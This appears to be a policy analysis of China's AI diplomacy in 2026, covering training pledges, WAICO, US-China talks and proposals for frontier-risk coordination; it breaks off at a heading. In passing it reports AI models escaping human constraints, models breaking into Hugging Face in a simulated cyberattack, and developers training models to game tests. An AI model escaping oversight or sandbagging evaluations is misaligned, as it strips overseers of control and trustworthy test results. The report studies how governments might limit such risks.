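Training has been a large part of China's AI diplomacy since 2024. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Chinese-drafted resolution on AI capacity-building. It encourages governments to help developing countries in ways such as training and sharing knowledge, but it is only a recommendation, so no country has to pay for anything. Two months later, China announced its own assistance programme, the Capacity-Building Action Plan.

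A series of workshops in Beijing followed. The second, at Tsinghua University in May 2025, lasted six days and had 37 representatives from 35 developing countries, according to China Daily (2025). Another, at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026, had representatives from 37 countries, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026).

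In October 2026, China released a progress report on the Action Plan at the Global Governance Forum in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) covers the foreign ministry's comments on the report but gives no figures from it. The report may well contain totals for the training so far, and would be a better source for them than news stories about single courses.

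Xi made the largest promise in July 2026, when he said China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years (Xinhua, *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries*, 2026). An earlier promise was for Africa alone. According to the education researchers Xu Qian and Zhu Jian in China Education Daily, a 2024 plan for digital cooperation set a target of training 1,000 digital specialists jointly with African countries within three years.

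| Promise | What China or its partners promised | What news reports show so far |
|---|---|---|
| China-Africa digital plan, 2024 | 1,000 digital specialists in three years | No total in Xu and Zhu's article |
| China-Africa AI computing programme | Lecturers from 52 countries, in the long term | Lecturers from 10 countries (11 according to Ghedira) |
| Second group of that programme, 2026 | 15 lecturers | A call for applications |
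| Xi's pledge, July 2026 | 5,000 places in five years | At least one workshop since then, with 37 countries; total unclear |

Xi made the pledge in the last row less than five months ago, so it is too early to call it a failure. But it may be hard to check even in 2031, because the announcement doesn't specify which courses count. A week of lectures for a diplomat and a year of programming classes for an engineer could each fill one place.

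The pledge is also small for the number of countries it is meant to serve. It offers 5,000 places over five years, or 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members, so each would get seven or eight places a year on average. Nigeria alone has a programme called 3 Million Technical Talent, and three million is 600 times the total number of places China has pledged.

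The pledge could also involve less teaching than it sounds. If every course lasted a week, the 5,000 places would add up to 5,000 weeks of study, about as much as 55 students get from a three-year degree with 30 weeks of teaching a year. But if all the places went to lecturers who each taught 40 students a year, those lecturers could reach 200,000 people annually. The effect of the pledge therefore depends heavily on who gets the places and what they can do afterwards.

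### Do short courses leave lasting skills?

China's science ministry hosted a training course in Shanghai from 11 to 25 April 2026. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026) reports that 21 people from 12 countries heard from 18 lecturers on subjects including steel production, prospecting for minerals with seismic waves, AI standards and business models for smartphones. Nobody could learn to do all of these in 15 days, and few participants would need to. The course largely fits a sceptic's view that a week or two is long enough to make friends and see how China does things, but too short to learn a technical skill.

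Several of the lectures were about China. One covered how the country balances development and security in its AI governance. In another, an associate dean of Fudan University's School of Marxism discussed how recent advances in AI relate to China's model of government. Speakers from ByteDance, MiniMax and the phone maker OPPO spoke about their industries, and the group visited Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The organisers said participants gained a "deeper awareness" of China's AI industry, governance and experience. Some participants also hoped for joint research with Chinese institutions.

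Chinese officials and media are open about this purpose. People's Daily Online praises a short course in Chongqing for countries along the Mekong river because it offers them "Chinese experience" (中国经验) in governing and applying AI. At the Peking University workshop in September, Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, gave participants a diplomatic message as much as a lesson when he warned them against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolise AI resources.

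A course that spreads Chinese practice can still be useful. An official drafting a country's first AI law can learn a lot from spending a week hearing how another government wrote its own, especially if the official also hears from the EU and the United States. A lecturer with a friend at BAAI has someone to ask when the software fails. The Chinese influence in the lecturers' programme is also mostly technical, and FlagOS is open-source, so African universities can keep using it if their relationship with BAAI breaks down.

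Partner governments have mostly been positive about the training. Chola Milambo, Zambia's ambassador to the UN, called the May 2025 workshop "extremely significant" for carrying out the UN resolution, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Johnson Tamunopreye Bareyi, who directs e-government at Nigeria's communications ministry, told China Economic Net that Nigeria wanted China's help with people and infrastructure. These comments show that governments want the training, but they are weak evidence that it works. Milambo co-chairs a UN group on AI capacity-building with China, and guests at a Chinese event are unlikely to criticise their hosts.

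Participants have also suggested changes to the training. At the opening of the September course in Shanghai, Winfred Mbatha Kitaka, a Kenyan curriculum official, asked for short exchanges to become stable partnerships between institutions. Guy Jean-Noel Genevieve, an education official from Mauritius, said that knowing a subject is different from knowing how to teach it, and that training should help teachers turn limited equipment into workable lessons. Ghedira said that support must continue after participants go home and that African institutions must take ownership of it. BAAI has signed or is negotiating agreements with several African universities, which could meet part of this request.

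Robert Lisinge of the UN Economic Commission for Africa told Xinhua that African countries should put long-term skills and infrastructure ahead of simply importing technology. He asked partners to help build data centres so that Africans can train advanced models at their own institutions. He estimates that only 2 percent of Africa's data is stored on the continent. On this view, even excellent courses are of little use to people who lack the computers to run their programs.

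Google is paying for a similar effort. AIMS South Africa's *The programme* describes a plan to help 30 universities in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa teach a semester-long AI course by 2028. Google DeepMind wrote the curriculum, which has more than 40 sets of practical exercises, and University College London supplied the teaching materials. The first workshop lasted only five days, but lecturers go home with a complete course. BAAI's lecturers are supposed to develop their own courses, which is harder but may suit local needs better. Google's plan also reflects a company's ideas and leaves out most of the continent. It does include ten universities in Nigeria, which had none in BAAI's first group.

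## What does it propose on safety and common rules?

The white paper reportedly proposes "security governance coordination" as one of its four paths for cooperation, but press accounts don't specify who would coordinate what. Their main example is a language model for legal work, which does nothing to limit dangerous AI. Chinese officials were more specific elsewhere in 2026. China has also begun talks with the United States that cover *frontier risk*, the danger that the most capable AI systems could cause severe harm through misuse or loss of human control. The two governments have agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

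"Security" is probably a translation of 安全, which can mean either safety or security. The path could therefore involve keeping AI under human control, protecting data or stopping cyberattacks, and a government invited to join would have to ask which of these is meant.

### Renmin University's legal model

The case is the Foreign-Related Rule of Law Large Model 2.0. According to the Science and Technology Daily, Renmin University released the model, which combines legal rules, court precedents and "governance practice data" from major legal systems. "Foreign-related rule of law" (涉外法治) is a Chinese policy term for the laws, courts and lawyers that China needs in its dealings with other countries, such as trade disputes and sanctions by other governments. Xi made it the subject of a Politburo study session in November 2023.

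A Chinese machinery maker, for example, could ask such a model in ordinary language when the company may dismiss workers at a new plant in Brazil. The model would find the Brazilian rules and the court decisions that applied them, and draft an answer in Chinese. This could save a junior lawyer days of reading, but the lawyer would still have to check every citation, because language models sometimes invent them. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The press accounts of version 2.0 give no error rate.

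An earlier version of the legal model appeared at a November 2025 internet conference in Wuzhen, eastern China. Renmin University of China's *RUC releases series of achievements on "AI+" at WIC Wuzhen Summit* (2025) lists it with an AI assistant for community officials and a database of policy tools, and credits the group with "more precise policy execution". A university official spoke about the safety of AI models at a different session, so the university seems to have presented the legal model as a use of AI in law and government rather than as a safety measure.

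Only members of the Global Law Education Cooperation Alliance can use version 2.0, as far as the press accounts show. China's open-weight models are much more widely available. If members reach the legal model over the internet, their questions probably go to computers that the university controls, which would worry a lawyer with a confidential case.

Renmin is also doing joint research with nearly 30 leading law schools, including Oxford's, on what the newspaper calls "AI rule-of-law governance". This could cover who pays when a self-driving car injures someone, or whether a judge may rely on an algorithm's prediction that a prisoner will reoffend. The newspaper names only Oxford and cites no publications. It is also unclear whether Oxford itself signed an agreement or just a few of its academics are taking part.

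Neither the model nor the research is an agreement between states, although the newspaper puts both under "security and governance cooperation".

| Activity | Example | Who would have to act differently |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for legal work | A lawyer asks Renmin's model about Brazilian labour law | Nobody |
| Research on AI law | Scholars in Beijing and Oxford compare rules on liability | Nobody, unless lawmakers or courts adopt their ideas |
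| An agreement between states to limit AI | Two governments forbid the release of models that fail a safety test | AI developers in both countries |

Research can help countries reach an agreement. If legal scholars had already compared how their countries define a "serious incident", negotiators would have less to argue about. But a government could fund such research for years without asking any developer to hold back a model.

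### What coordination on frontier risk would need

The available accounts of the white paper do not mention shared tests, incident reports, agreed danger thresholds, or a way to verify that everyone keeps an agreement. Countries would need at least these measures to limit frontier risk together. The full text may discuss some or all of them.

Shared tests would let governments measure the same danger in the same way. For example, a Chinese laboratory could repeat the simulated network attack that American and British government testers ran with Kimi K3. The three governments could then find out whether they disagreed about the model or only about how to test it. But a cyberattack test reveals some of what its designers know, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to do well or badly on them. Governments might have to share the method and keep the questions secret.

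Incident reports matter most when a government could mistake an accident for an attack. If the American models that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have blamed the US government. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as systems become more autonomous (in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). An early warning would help if the other government believed it.

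A danger threshold is a test result above which developers must act, for example by adding safeguards or cancelling a release. The choice of threshold can determine which country's companies have to act. In the simulated attack, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts despite its safeguards, and the two best American models succeeded six and seven times with their safeguards off. The rules below are hypothetical and are applied to these real results.

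| Possible rule | Kimi K3 | The two best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict models that succeed in at least half of attempts with safeguards off | Allowed | Restricted |
| Restrict models that succeed in at least one attempt in ten with safeguards off | Restricted | Restricted |
| Restrict models that will attempt the attack in their public version | Restricted | Allowed, if their safeguards hold |

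China would probably prefer the first rule and the United States the third, and each could defend its choice on safety grounds. The second may be stricter than either government wants. Any rule for open-weight models would have to apply before release, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Verification is probably the hardest of the four. Inspectors can count missiles, but a trained model is a set of files that someone can copy in hours, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is training. Governments could inspect developers' records, track advanced chips or send outside testers into companies, but all of these would expose commercial or military secrets. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, writes in the same collection that verification problems and distrust already complicate Chinese-American talks on nuclear weapons and AI,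 and recommends making more progress on less sensitive subjects.

### China's official positions in 2026

The Chinese government has gone further on these questions than the reported white paper. In June, Zhou Haibing of the NDRC offered to "explore" cooperation on regulating AI and, according to the National Business Daily, also spoke of managing risks and strengthening prevention. In the July speech that supplied the white paper's principles, Xi called for a global governance framework "at an early date" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026).

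The host of the Shanghai conference gave more detail in a chair's statement, a document that presents the host's view of a meeting and that other participants do not sign. People's Daily Online published the text on 17 July, the first of the conference's four days, so it must predate most of the discussions.

The English text, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), has 15 points, four of them mainly about risk. In one, the statement warns that advances in frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asks the leading AI companies to develop their models "with prudence", fit them with "necessary guardrails" and deploy them safely. In another, it says that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, should have clear limits on what they may decide, and that there should be ways to trace their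 actions and raise an alarm. In a point about terrorists and organised criminals, it also asks for emergency response mechanisms "on a global scale".

Besides those four points, the statement recommends that countries recognise one another's standards. A company could then show in one country that its product is safe and sell it in another without having to prove it again. The stated aim is to make cooperation cheaper. Recognition would improve safety only if the shared standard was good, because a weak test in one country would let a dangerous product into all the others.

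The statement comes closest to meeting the four requirements where it covers incident response and standards. It doesn't set a danger threshold or describe any method of verification. A company could satisfy the sentence on guardrails with almost any safeguard, because the statement doesn't define "necessary".

A domestic law could be stricter. On 3 November, three days after the white paper came out, the NDRC said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'", a report on the Chinese news site ifeng. The life cycle runs from the choice of training data through testing and release to the system's retirement. Until now China has relied largely on separate rules for particular services. In April 2026, for example, five government departments issued interim measures for AI services that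 imitate human companions.

This plan could affect foreign users of Chinese AI more than any other proposal in the white paper. If Chinese law required developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, people everywhere would benefit, including in countries with no AI regulator. Developers might also release fewer open models, or release them later. The standards could instead focus on political content and data protection, as many existing Chinese rules do, and would then do little to reduce the risks from the most advanced models.

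Also in November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence", Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

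Sheehan's point is that the warning appeared in *Qiushi*. Chinese scientists have voiced such fears for years, but *Qiushi* explains the Party's thinking to its own officials, and its editors would be unlikely to print a warning that the leadership considered foolish. The essay therefore weakens the doubt Rebecca Arcesati expressed in July about whether China's leaders share safety researchers' worry that AI could pursue its own goals. But an essay does not commit the government to anything, so a rule that burdened Chinese companies would be better evidence.

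### Talks with the United States

China and the United States first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes them as a mismatch. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. The two countries made more progress in November 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons.

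The current talks date from President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors such as terrorists. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that on 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

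The first meeting of the China-US dialogue on AI took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) said the leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the governments announced a more modest result the next day: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

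The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just machines far cleverer than people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence".

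In late September, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what the next round of China-US talks might discuss. Its commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been short and the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggests that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country fails to report. It also calls for other countries to have a voice. The list is practical and covers the thresholds and incident reports that frontier coordination would need, but it is not an official agenda.

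Bessent described a similar agenda in a speech on 10 November. The talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, adds that Bessent wanted a channel through which either side could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a model escaped from a laboratory at night, someone would have to receive the alert, understand it and have the authority to act on it.

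Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to many more military decisions, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list drawn up by a machine. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator and gives no details of the guardrails, so its report is weak evidence that the two governments have agreed on specific limits.

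It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 24 November column for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. So far, the talks have produced a promised warning channel and some broad principles, but no published tests, thresholds or means of verification.

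### Does the focus on development crowd out frontier risk?

Most of the white paper's reported contents, like most of the points in the Shanghai statement, are about using and spreading AI. One view is that this leaves too little attention for frontier risk, since officials and experts have limited time and a new farm project is easier to show to visitors than a disaster that did not happen. The Geneva talks support this view, because China's wish for American chips, which it needs for development, took up a meeting that the Americans had meant for extreme risks. So does the white paper's reported example of security cooperation, a legal research tool, which would be an unlikely choice if frontier risk were the priority.

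Other countries share this emphasis. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, finds that governments everywhere have put development at the centre of AI policy since 2025 and given security less weight. Yao attributes much of the change to the West. Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes, and the AI summits in Paris and India moved away from safety towards innovation and investment. Yao works at a Chinese centre that promotes China's approach, but these events are easy to check.

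The opposite view is that cooperating on useful projects makes it easier to cooperate on AI's dangers. Sun suggests that China and the United States run joint pilot projects in fields such as disaster management, disease forecasting and farming. These would bring "elements of collaboration" into a mostly competitive relationship and might modestly improve it. A practical argument for providing training and equipment is that a country may need some AI expertise of its own before it can take part in any safety agreement. A government can do little with a warning about a rogue AI system if it has nobody who can understand it.

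This argument is stronger for developing countries than for China and the United States. Poor countries have little reason to join talks that are only about restricting a technology they barely have, and help with farming or health care gives them one. China and the United States already have the expertise but lack trust in each other, and history suggests that friendly projects are not enough to build it. The Soviet Union gave huge quantities of vaccine to the campaign that eradicated smallpox while secretly developing the smallpox virus as a weapon. The vaccine saved many lives, but other governments learned nothing about the weapons programme from the donations.

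Development and safety conflict most directly over chips. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should reject any deal that eases export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Xiao, by contrast, objects that the United States views AI too much in terms of rivalry and containment, which leaves less room for cooperation on shared risks. If China made chips a condition for safety talks, its development goals would block the talks. That does not seem to have happened in November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, and BigGo Finance reports that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting. Bessent still returned with an agreement on military AI.

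Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue that continuing AI talks with China would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing could share as little as possible for the same reason.

The disagreement about who should make the rules may be harder to settle than the balance between development and safety. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September a reporter had asked Guo whether China was giving up its broad, multilateral approach for the narrower American focus on safety and warnings. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the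 United States directly, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China can do both for now because a warning channel needs only two countries, but a danger threshold would need more, since a developer in a third country could release a model that China and the United States had both agreed to hold back.

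## Which organisations could carry out its proposals, and who offers an alternative?

The NDRC, China's planning agency, is best placed to carry out most of the white paper's proposals. Its action plan of July 2026 covers all four paths in the paper, and unlike the paper's compilers, it has influence over Chinese companies and local governments. WAICO, the new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, might do more in the long run. Thirty-eight countries had signed its founding agreement by November 2026, but China was still preparing it to start work. No organisation seems to have the authority to coordinate security across borders.

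Developing countries also have alternatives to China. The United States promotes complete packages of American AI, while the United Nations offers scientific advice and a forum but little technology. The best-documented cases suggest that countries with a choice usually combine suppliers.

### Who could carry out each path

The Science and Technology Daily lists the white paper's four paths without naming anyone to carry them out. These are the likeliest candidates:

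| Path | Who could carry it out | What they have | What is not evident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing technological capabilities | Chinese AI companies and the NDRC | Finished open-weight models, and a government plan | Money for computing power in other countries |
| Cooperation on livelihoods | China's weather administration, its aid agency and companies | Staff, working systems and an aid fund | Who chooses the projects and checks the results |
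| Coordination on security governance | The NDRC, and WAICO once it operates | An area of the July plan, and the right to set up working groups | Authority over developers abroad |
| Capacity-building | Chinese ministries and universities | Courses already under way, and Xi's pledge of 5,000 places | A budget |

The NDRC's AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan comes closest to a programme of work. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight areas, which fit the four paths well. High-quality data, access to computing power and open-source sharing belong to the path on technology. Applications across industries and AI "for the common good" fall mostly under livelihoods. Rules and standards belong to safety governance, and the joint training of talent to capacity-building. The plan predates the white paper, so it may well have been the white paper's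 starting point.

News accounts of the plan give no budget or deadlines. One of the plan's more specific measures, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), encourages countries to build international open-source communities together. Software developers already build such communities without waiting for governments. Providing computing power is harder, because someone has to keep paying for the chips and electricity.

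The livelihoods path depends least on any new organisation. The weather administration has already donated a city version of its MAZU warning system to Djibouti, according to 魏 and 周. Companies also sell this kind of help. In 2025 a Chinese firm fitted out an automated rubber factory in Malaysia, and People's Daily Online reports that labour costs on the new line fell by 20 to 30 percent. Companies left to themselves would mostly serve the better-off developing countries, because a factory owner can pay for such a system out of the savings but a clinic in Niger can't. Aid would have to cover the rest.

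China had made a broader offer a year earlier. It announced the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative on 23 September 2025, at a meeting on development in New York. The full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), invites every country to run five "campaigns":

- public well-being, including telemedicine and fairer access to good teaching
- technological advancement, mainly faster scientific research
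- industrial application, including new jobs and stable supply chains
- cultural prosperity, such as the digital preservation of old buildings and art
- talent cultivation, through shared courses and exchanges

The Initiative provides no money, deadline or organisation for any of its campaigns. It has no campaign on safety, only a line in the preamble that expresses the hope that development and "greater security" will reinforce each other. It therefore supports three of the white paper's paths in principle and adds almost nothing to the one on security.

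### What WAICO is

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to close the gap in digital technology and AI.

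Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat there, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

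WAICO's Council takes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. According to SESEC, the Council can admit other states and intergovernmental bodies as observers and set up working groups. The RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, lists three main functions for WAICO in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making sure systems from different suppliers work together, and supporting open-source software. None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a laboratory or stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

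Published accounts don't give the Council's voting rules. If each member has one vote and a majority decides, a group of small countries could outvote China, whereas under consensus any member, including China, could block a decision. Funding could matter more than either rule, because a host that paid most of the salaries would have a large influence on the Secretariat however the Council voted. The accounts also give no budget or scale of contributions.

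#### Members

The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37, and by 9 November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

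At least seven of ASEAN's 11 members have signed. Starr (2026) names Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar among the first 29 signatories, and Brunei and Vietnam have also signed. India was not among the founders, and Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* notes that no major Western economy joined either. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) describes the first signatories as countries of the Global South, which is roughly right, although Russia and Belarus don't fit easily in that group.

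#### Ratification

Signing a treaty usually shows that a government intends to join it. The treaty binds a country only after that country has approved it under its own law, and it normally takes effect once enough members have done so. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, a week after the white paper came out. Russia's government accepted it in a decision published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Sputnik. Reports on the two decisions don't include the number of ratifications the agreement needs to take effect.

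The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that China was the first to ratify the treaty. In Xinhua's report of the briefing, he still referred to a preparatory process and promised to push for the organisation to start work in earnest, with a focus on practical projects and capacity-building for the Global South. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily praised the ratification, which took less than four months, as the fastest possible response. That is quick for an international treaty, but the organisation also needs a head, staff and money before it can train anyone.

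#### What analysts expect of it

*China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), an article from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that China's bid to lead on AI rules would win little support without its impressive models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference opened. If the argument is right, WAICO's appeal depends partly on private companies that could stop publishing their models' weights, by choice or on Beijing's orders.

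*China's WAICO Initiative*, from the Turkish think tank ANKASAM, is more hopeful about China's partners. It suggests that WAICO could grow from a one-way arrangement into a truly multilateral platform as more countries join. Adding members would probably not be enough, because a body of 80 members that all depended on Chinese funding would be less multilateral in practice than one of 20 that shared the costs.

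Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed in Shanghai that WAICO create an international network of AI schools, centres of excellence and academic partnerships, according to Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026). This is a sensible project for a new organisation because universities could join one at a time and members would not first have to agree on rules.

In the same article, three academics comment favourably on the conference. Josef Gregory Mahoney, who teaches politics at East China Normal University in Shanghai, cites "tangible outcomes" such as crop monitoring by Kenyan farmers and the digitisation of cultural collections in Latin America. But WAICO was four days old when the article appeared, so it cannot have produced these outcomes. If the projects work, they are evidence that Chinese and foreign institutions can cooperate without such a body.

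### The cooperation centres

China's AI application cooperation centres are less ambitious than WAICO but further along. In July 2026 Xi promised centres with six regional groupings, and three of those groupings already had a centre in some form.

| Partner | State of the centre |
|---|---|
| SCO | A Chinese centre with a director since at least June 2026; Xi announced an SCO centre again in September |
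| BRICS | A centre for AI development and cooperation, which China set up before the pledge |
| ASEAN | Work on a centre began in 2025 |
| Arab League | Promised in July 2026 |
| African Union | Promised in July 2026 |
| Community of Latin American and Caribbean States | Promised in July 2026 |
| Malaysia (outside the pledge) | Two centres, open since June 2026 |

A count of China's results should therefore not include the first three twice. The reported "construction" of the ASEAN centre is also ambiguous, because the Chinese word 建设 can mean setting up an institution or putting up a building.

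The two Malaysian centres, in Qinzhou and Kuala Lumpur, best illustrate what such places do. 魏 and 周 report that both run on one technical system and demonstrate uses of it suited to each location. They seem to be partly showrooms, where a Malaysian manufacturer can see a Chinese product at work before buying it. That would be useful to both sides, though it is closer to trade promotion than to the open sharing of know-how the white paper describes.

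The SCO centre's stated aims are wider. The Tianjin forum that launched the plan for it also covered joint research, according to *China-SCO AI forum charts path toward inclusive digital development* (He, 2025). A political agreement also backs the centre. Oleg Kopylov, a deputy secretary-general of the SCO, told China Daily (2025) that member states had adopted a plan for AI cooperation and that AI was among the organisation's fastest-growing areas of work. Kopylov spoke of connecting members' AI and digital infrastructure, which would require India and Pakistan, both members, to trust each other with theirs.

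These centres all focus on using AI, and reports on them mention no work on testing dangerous models. They could therefore support the white paper's paths on technology, livelihoods and capacity, but probably not the one on security governance.

### What others offer

#### The American export programme

President Trump ordered the programme in July 2025, in an executive order titled *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. A "stack" is everything an AI service needs, from chips to the program on the user's screen. Under the order, groups of American companies propose complete packages to the Commerce Department. Each package must include:

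- chips, servers and cloud services
- systems for preparing data
- AI models
- measures to keep the models secure
- applications for particular fields, such as health care or farming

The companies also have to name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support after consulting the State and Defense Departments, among others. The chosen packages can receive help such as federal loans, loan guarantees and feasibility studies.

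This could give the West African health ministry that wants an assistant for midwives a working service from one group of suppliers, and an American loan might cover part of the cost. The ministry would depend on those suppliers, as any buyer of a finished service does. Every package also has to comply with American export controls, so a later change in Washington's policy could affect what the ministry can buy.

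The order treats safety mostly as protecting the systems from attack and sets no limits on how dangerous a model may be. This fits the wider Western shift away from safety that Yao describes.

The United States also organises the supply of chips through Pax Silica, a group of countries formed in Washington in December 2025. It had 24 members by July 2026, according to Starr, and India is one of them. According to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, contrasts WAICO's openness with an American approach built on export controls and exclusive blocs. This oversimplifies the difference, because Washington withholds its best chips from China but is eager to sell AI to most other countries, and China promises openness only for "non-sensitive" technology.

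#### The United Nations

The UN has set up two bodies for AI, which the General Assembly defined in a resolution of 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it might cause. They write for governments but don't tell them which policies to adopt, and they leave out military uses. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings and their own experience.

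The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. 魏 and 周 report that the panel urged countries to act quickly on governance while recognising AI's large benefits. They also say that delegates in Geneva generally said they did not want an "AI iron curtain". 魏 and 周 are Xinhua reporters, so their summary probably gives more weight to complaints about technology blocs, which suit China's case, than to delegates' other remarks.

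Nearly every country can take part in the UN's work, including those with no AI industry. But neither the panel, which is the UN's main scientific body on AI, nor the General Assembly can require a company to hand over a model for testing. The United States also voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so the panel lacks the support of the country with the leading developers.

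On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a stronger alternative, asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year"). Oversight by people outside the companies would fill one of the biggest gaps in the present arrangements. But governments would first have to agree to it, and Trump had spoken against global regulation four days earlier in Shenzhen. A framework that includes the United States therefore looks unlikely by November 2027, and one without it would miss many of the most capable models.

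#### The Paris Call

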